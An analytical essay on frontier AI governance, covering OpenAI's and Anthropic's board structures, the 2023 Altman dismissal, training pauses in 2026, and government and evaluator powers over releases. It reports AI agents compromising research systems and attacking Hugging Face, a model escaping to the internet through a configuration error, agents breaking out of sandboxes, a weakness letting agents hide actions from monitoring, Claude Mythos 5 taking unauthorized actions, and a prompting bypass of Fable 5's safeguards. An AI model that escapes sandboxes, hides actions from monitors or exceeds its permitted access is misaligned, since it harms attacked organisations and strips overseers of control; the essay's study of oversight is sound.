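### The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's operating company through Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove directors. Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it does the reverse. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the equity and Microsoft held about 27%, but Microsoft's stake did not entitle it to appoint any directors.

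On paper, the foundation's power is more complete than the LTBT's because it covers every seat. No founder or employee class elects its own directors. Even if other shareholders managed to remove a director, only the foundation could appoint the replacement.

The overlap between the two boards weakens this power. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, would be voting on their own seats if the foundation wanted to replace the company's board over a dangerous release. Anthropic's trustees have fewer seats to fill, but they don't overlap with the company's board in this way.

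The foundation's board also chooses its own members and has no shareholders or trustees above it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it but don't appoint anyone.

OpenAI's planned public share offering would not by itself end the foundation's right to appoint directors. New investors would buy a class of stock without that right, much as Anthropic's did. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the foundation should be able to block a change to Class N. The greater danger is that it might agree to one. Underwriters or large investors could ask to appoint some directors as a condition of supporting the sale, and the foundation would gain financially from a higher share price.

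If the company were listed and the foundation dismissed its directors, the share price would react within minutes, and employees and investors would see what the decision had cost them. On the other hand, a listing would require the company to disclose its share classes and governance risks in a prospectus, which is how outsiders learned the details of Anthropic's.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

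At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of a class of stock with ten votes per share. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes, enough to elect the entire board, while owning roughly an eighth of the equity. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases, but Zuckerberg is chief executive and also controls the election of the directors who could overrule him. No trust or foundation can appoint directors.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also has shares with ten votes each, most of which belong to its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Together the two men hold a little over half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, so people who don't run the company day to day can, at least formally, remove a Google chief executive.

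SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and controlling shareholder. This arguably matters more at xAI than at the other two companies, because xAI has not named anyone in its published rules who approves releases. In practice, whoever makes that decision can keep the job only with Musk's consent.

Founder control can support caution as well as haste. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year without fear of a shareholder revolt, which few chief executives could do. But the company's safety then depends on the judgment of one or two people, and the directors cannot overrule them for long. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up separate bodies to avoid this. OpenAI's board tested such an arrangement in 2023.

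### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had full legal control of the business. It had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat or vote on the board.

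On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

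Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

By the end of Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

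Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In exchange, Altman agreed to an investigation and did not immediately regain his own seat. He rejoined in March 2024. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo has stayed on the board, and he now sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

The directors agreed to reverse their decision because the company they controlled was about to lose nearly all its staff, and a board can't order employees to stay. The reversal required their cooperation because only they could appoint their replacements. Nobody had outvoted them or found a legal flaw in their decision.

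Several circumstances made that threat unusually credible. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so employees could expect to continue similar work there. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Personal loyalty and anger at the lack of an explanation surely mattered too, and these motives are hard to separate from the financial one.

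### What the two sides concluded about formal power

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted on a shortened timeline without warning major stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

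Many critics of the old board concluded that it had used a legitimate power badly. A board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive needs evidence it can show to employees, a successor who will stay and some idea of what the largest investor will do. The directors had a successor for about two days. On this view, the structure was sound, and better preparation might have let the decision stand.

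Toner and McCauley disagreed. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, they defended the dismissal and concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had joined the board believing that OpenAI's unusual structure might let it govern itself, but now wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Toner also said in an interview that month that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

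Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that WilmerHale had not found that concerns about product safety or security led to the dismissal. This weakens the popular account in which a cautious board tried to stop a reckless release and lost. The directors' stated complaint was about honesty. That also matters for safety, because a board that can't rely on the chief executive's reports can't judge whether a model is safe to release.

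Better preparation would probably have helped the old board, at least with the employees who signed because they had heard no reasons, but it would not have removed the pending share sale or Microsoft's offer. The critics are right about how the directors acted, but Toner and McCauley give the better account of the pressures the board faced.

Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if their directors dismissed Dario Amodei. Employees would have formal votes as well as the option to resign, and could help the founders override the trust. Amazon and Google have no general votes, but neither did Microsoft at OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic also depends on large companies for computing power. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights beyond those their shares give them, including over when it can draw on financing, although this doesn't show that any supplier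 has used them to apply pressure. The trustees would have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because they could replace directors one at a time, over months, and let the new board build its case before confronting anyone.

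## Who can limit or stop training

A board worried about a model could limit its training run, or stop it partway through, before anyone proposes a release. But the published approval rules mostly concern releases, and much less is public about who may start, limit or stop a training run.

### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, predicting takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of roughly six.

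For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. It works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at a task. Each attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the training software then discards it.

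People often use "compute threshold" to mean a level of compute that triggers legal duties, a level at which a company's staff must run new tests, or a cap on the size of a training run. Of these, only a cap limits training by itself.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model in the example would be well above the European threshold but at only about a third of the Californian one. With the same number of parameters, it would need about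 56 trillion training tokens to reach the Californian threshold.

Neither law sets a maximum, and a developer doesn't need permission to exceed either figure. California's duties barely cover the training run itself. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

### Triggers for new tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Doubling both raw computation and algorithmic efficiency would have triggered a test.

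The policy paired this interval with a sixfold safety buffer. Staff were supposed to design tests that a model would fail while it still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If a model narrowly passed, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. This matters more than the three-day delay, because without a reliable buffer, a good result doesn't show that the model will stay safe until the next test.

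Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger until its February 2026 rewrite, which replaced it with periodic Risk Reports. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. In the current OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, planned deployments are the main trigger for tests.

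There is a decent case for dropping these multiples. A company can make a model much more dangerous with a modest amount of reinforcement learning or better tools, so the size of the training run may be a poor guide to the danger. But staff can calculate a multiple before they know what the model can do.

Since August 2026, OpenAI's newest internal rule has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody has to judge that capability while the model is still changing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

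### The absence of a published cap

None of the large American developers appears to have published a compute cap, a limit on how much computation a training run may use, that its board or a committee votes on. The closest thing in 2026 was OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI didn't publish the run's size.

A compute cap would be easier to check than a judgment about safeguards, at least for someone with access to the company's records, but it would loosen as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's worked example, the same cap would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years. Directors would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would be choosing among many possible numbers instead of voting yes or no.

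Boards influence computation through spending, since directors normally approve a company's largest contracts. These contracts tend to discourage a cap on computation, because a company that has promised to pay for chips loses money whenever it leaves them idle. Approving one therefore also makes a later pause more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

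### OpenAI's first pause and the Astra designation

OpenAI began halting work before it announced any pause. After discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training on 20 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

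OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra. It held back the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, for longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued under stricter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and placed a separate set of restrictions on internal work with that model. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they did not meet the new security requirements. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

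A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two others that were previously unknown. In tests led by experts, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

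According to the same post, OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

Not For Private Gain says the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development once a model reaches the Critical level, and criticizes the company for improvising Astra's safeguards instead of setting the standard in advance. OpenAI says it restarted the run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. That is a reasonable defence on safety grounds, but a weaker answer to the complaint about procedure, because OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them within a few weeks, without updating the framework.

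### The September pause

On 2 September, an internal research model briefly used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI later gave this as the reason for its broader second pause, which covered training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models.

Reports differ on when OpenAI's pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI may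 have stopped several days before it told anyone. By either date, more than two weeks had passed since the research model's escape. Either OpenAI was slow to discover the escape, or it first thought the escape did not justify stopping.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It also barred internet access from frontier training. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

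Outside evaluators had some access, but not enough to confirm that OpenAI was ready to resume training. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

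### Who decided to stop and restart

OpenAI's public accounts name the company, and occasionally Sam Altman, but never a decision-maker.

| Step | Made public | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| Astra might be Critical; some Astra work paused | 7 August | Unsigned company post |
| Two-week pause; largest run on hold | 18 August | Unsigned company post, and Altman on social media |
| Astra designated Critical; largest run restarted on 28 August | 1 September | Unsigned company post |
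| Second pause | About 25 September | Company statement |
| Training resumed on 1 October | 23 October | Company statement |

None of these announcements attributes the decision to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive or the board. Altman wrote that "we have paused some frontier RL training", which could mean his own decision or the company's. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG should have determined whether Astra was Critical. The 1 September post also states that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the wording the SAG uses to recommend deployment. The SAG probably reviewed Astra, but that doesn't show who ordered the pauses. It is also unclear who at the company decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause.

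The clearest new power to stop training belongs to employees well below executive level. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". They don't appear to need an executive's approval. In June, before this rule, responders let a suspicious evaluation continue.

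It is less clear who can restart training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were unclear. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later and doesn't seem to have published the new rules. Restarting is arguably the more important decision, because a responder may stop a run for only an hour, while whoever approves the restart accepts the risk for the rest of the run.

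### Whether the SSC's powers reach training

Under the October 2025 agreements, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Training is part of development, so the committee has the right to examine how OpenAI runs it. The OpenAI Foundation also describes the committee's role as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI".

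The committee's power to order a halt to training is less certain. The agreements mention halting a release but not a training run. They could be read as allowing the committee to stop a run as a safeguard like any other, particularly if the danger comes from the training itself. OpenAI could reply that halting a release is the most drastic measure the agreements give the committee.

The first reading seems better, because it would be odd to ask a committee to oversee development but let it act only after development was over. The committee's approval right could also easily cover the decision to restart a run after an accident. But OpenAI hasn't published the wording of that right, and nobody has publicly tested either reading. Zico Kolter testified about two formal requests for delay, but they concerned models awaiting release, and there is no public record of the committee ordering, approving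 or ending any of the training pauses.

If the committee can't stop training, the company's full board presumably could, as Anthropic's board could. But directors at both companies would first have to know about the training run.

### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

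The executives attached conditions. Anthropic wanted any mechanism for coordinated pacing to be "lawful, verifiable, effective". "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back products can be accused of running a cartel. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will do most of this only if the rest of the industry does too. Altman was more willing to go first. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In September he told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

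The government did not take up the request. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The two companies acted more alike than their statements suggested. On 14 August Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The pause may well have been under way when Anthropic made its argument.

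### One company stopping alone

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the September pause a good decision, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she doubted that the public could trust companies to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck". A company that stops alone may lose customers to a more capable rival, and Anthropic argues that a lone pause may not make the world safer.

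Anthropic's argument applies much better to some dangers than to others. If the worry is that somebody will soon build a model too powerful to control, one company's pause may only change who builds it. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI removed the danger by stopping those runs, whatever its competitors did. In most of the 2026 incidents, a company could likewise remove the danger by stopping its own runs, so the lack of an international agreement was a poor reason to keep training.

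However, the pauses are weak evidence that a company would accept a serious loss. One lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, although the largest run waited longer. Altman said the first pause would affect more distant releases and that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research but gave no figure, and it launched Astra in September.

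Yicai also quotes online commenters who pointed out that outsiders can't see what OpenAI's security work consisted of, and that a laboratory could cite safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a rival deciding whether to match a pause would want to know that the pause was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that he welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

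### Computation for safety work

A company that keeps training must also decide how much computation to devote to making the training safe. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a model rather than adjusting it) that it monitors. Constantin overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. If a company used 100 units of computation, 30 of them for monitored inference, the monitoring would use another 6 units.

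In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

The monitoring rule is more likely to last. A research team with a pledge has to compete with every other team for chips, and managers can put the team off until next month. The company can't run the most capable models with tools unless it monitors them, so monitoring's share grows automatically as the company runs them more. But managers could save money by choosing cheaper detectors or requiring them for fewer models, and a high monitoring budget doesn't pay for research on why models misbehave.

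OpenAI has not said who set the 20% or who may lower it. It describes the figure as a current estimate that varies substantially between workloads, so it reflects engineering choices rather than a minimum that anyone voted for. Anthropic comes slightly closer to naming someone, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the policy has enough resources, but it has not published a share of compute that the officer can insist on. At both companies, the executives who allocate compute to the next model also appear to decide how much is left for checking it.

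## Governments and outside evaluators with power over a release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that the company had released three days earlier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. Most outside bodies have much weaker powers over a release.

| Power | Who has it | Main limit |
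|---|---|---|
| Block or withdraw a model | The US Commerce Department, through export controls; the European Commission | Export controls fit this use poorly; the Commission's power covers only the EU market |
| Delay a release | The US government, by asking | The company can legally refuse |
| Demand information | The European Commission; California, New York and Illinois | State reporting duties mostly apply after something has gone wrong |
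| Publish a judgment | Evaluators such as METR | The company can redact some of what they write |

Courts can also order a company to stop, and a state attorney general can ask them to, as California's has done in suing OpenAI.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government acted after it learned of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

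The Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

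Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company considered the vulnerabilities minor, and later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An unnamed White House official defended the order to Politico as "a last resort", saying the administration had first spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

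Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have been right about the flaw and still have been slow to cooperate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it published its comparison with other models, while the government published no evidence.

To get the models back into use, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

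Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for these and future models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The government therefore kept some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

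### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model that day only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI cautioned that such limits "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Sam Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

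The government seems to have used no legal order here. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched Anthropic lose two models.

### The voluntary 30-day framework

Several companies were already letting the government test models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

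President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a more formal process, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

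- ask whether a model it is developing meets that definition;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. It also covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help make biological weapons might not qualify.

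Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials finished the framework by early August and told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted Astra, and Altman called the process "productive", but the public doesn't know what the reviewers found or whether they could have stopped the launch.

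The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to produce key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

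Conner makes the case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and tells companies when they may launch. Other companies could see from the order against Anthropic what might happen if they resisted, and two weeks later OpenAI did as the government asked. Conner worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

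Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is statutory, transparent and fair. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" when speaking to Semafor, so the label doesn't come only from the administration's political opponents.

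The administration says the framework is voluntary. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a legal outlet, argued that the president could not lawfully impose such a system without authority from an existing or new statute. The White House has defended the secrecy by arguing that national security tests may involve classified information and that it need not broadcast even unclassified details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, described the aim as getting the best technology deployed "as quickly and safely as possible".

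Conner has the better argument about how companies will behave. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two best models, and Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A rival's lawyers would be reckless to treat the next request as optional. But the evidence is one order and one request, both from June, before the framework existed. Later reviews may have been as cooperative as Altman suggests.

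A licensing law would leave companies better off in one respect, because it would normally state what a developer has to show and give the developer some way to appeal. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government still shut the model down three days after its release.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act sets out a written procedure of the kind the American system lacks. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer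 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A large developer might accept that fine to move quickly, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat. These powers do not require the company to get the Commission's approval before a launch.

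The Commission's first big test concerns accidents during testing in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. It asked the companies about these incidents in October. It sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported the same position two days later.

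*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and development done before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from their development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

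The Commission's reading seems reasonable for models a company already sells in Europe. It is harder to defend for models the company has never released, including at least one of those involved in the Hugging Face attack. If the exemption covers such models, the Commission's powers would begin only around the time of release, too late to prevent an accident of this kind.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

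California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

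Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws appears to specify which officer or committee must approve a release. California requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance practices but lets the company choose them. A developer could comply by giving a board committee a veto or by leaving everything to its chief executive. Audits may push companies somewhat to be clearer. But if auditors mostly check whether a company followed its own framework, they will have little to check in a phrase such as Google's "appropriate governance function."

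The reporting deadlines also depend on the company noticing the incident. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

A voluntary federal agreement covers more of companies' internal structure than these laws do. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, set up a team to make sure they work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,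 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord describes a committee of each company's own board, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. OpenAI may therefore need to set up a second committee or argue that the existing one qualifies.

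### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to postpone publication.

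None of the four can veto a release at either company. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank examiner reports to an agency that can restrict the bank's business. METR can only report its findings to the company and then to the public.

Redactions and delays therefore affect the main power these evaluators have. A company has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that attackers could use, but a redacted example may also be the best evidence for a criticism. Delays can matter just as much. If an assessor finished a critical report a week before a launch and agreed to wait a month, customers would have used the model for about three weeks before anyone outside could read the report. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the assessor can presumably refuse, but refusing might strain the relationship its access depends on.

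Evaluators can have much more influence if their findings reach someone who can act on them. The Amazon researchers had no authority over Fable 5, yet their report led to its withdrawal within three days of launch. METR and Redwood Research had less effect at OpenAI, which resumed training in October although they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they found.

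## Measuring voting power in yes-or-no decisions

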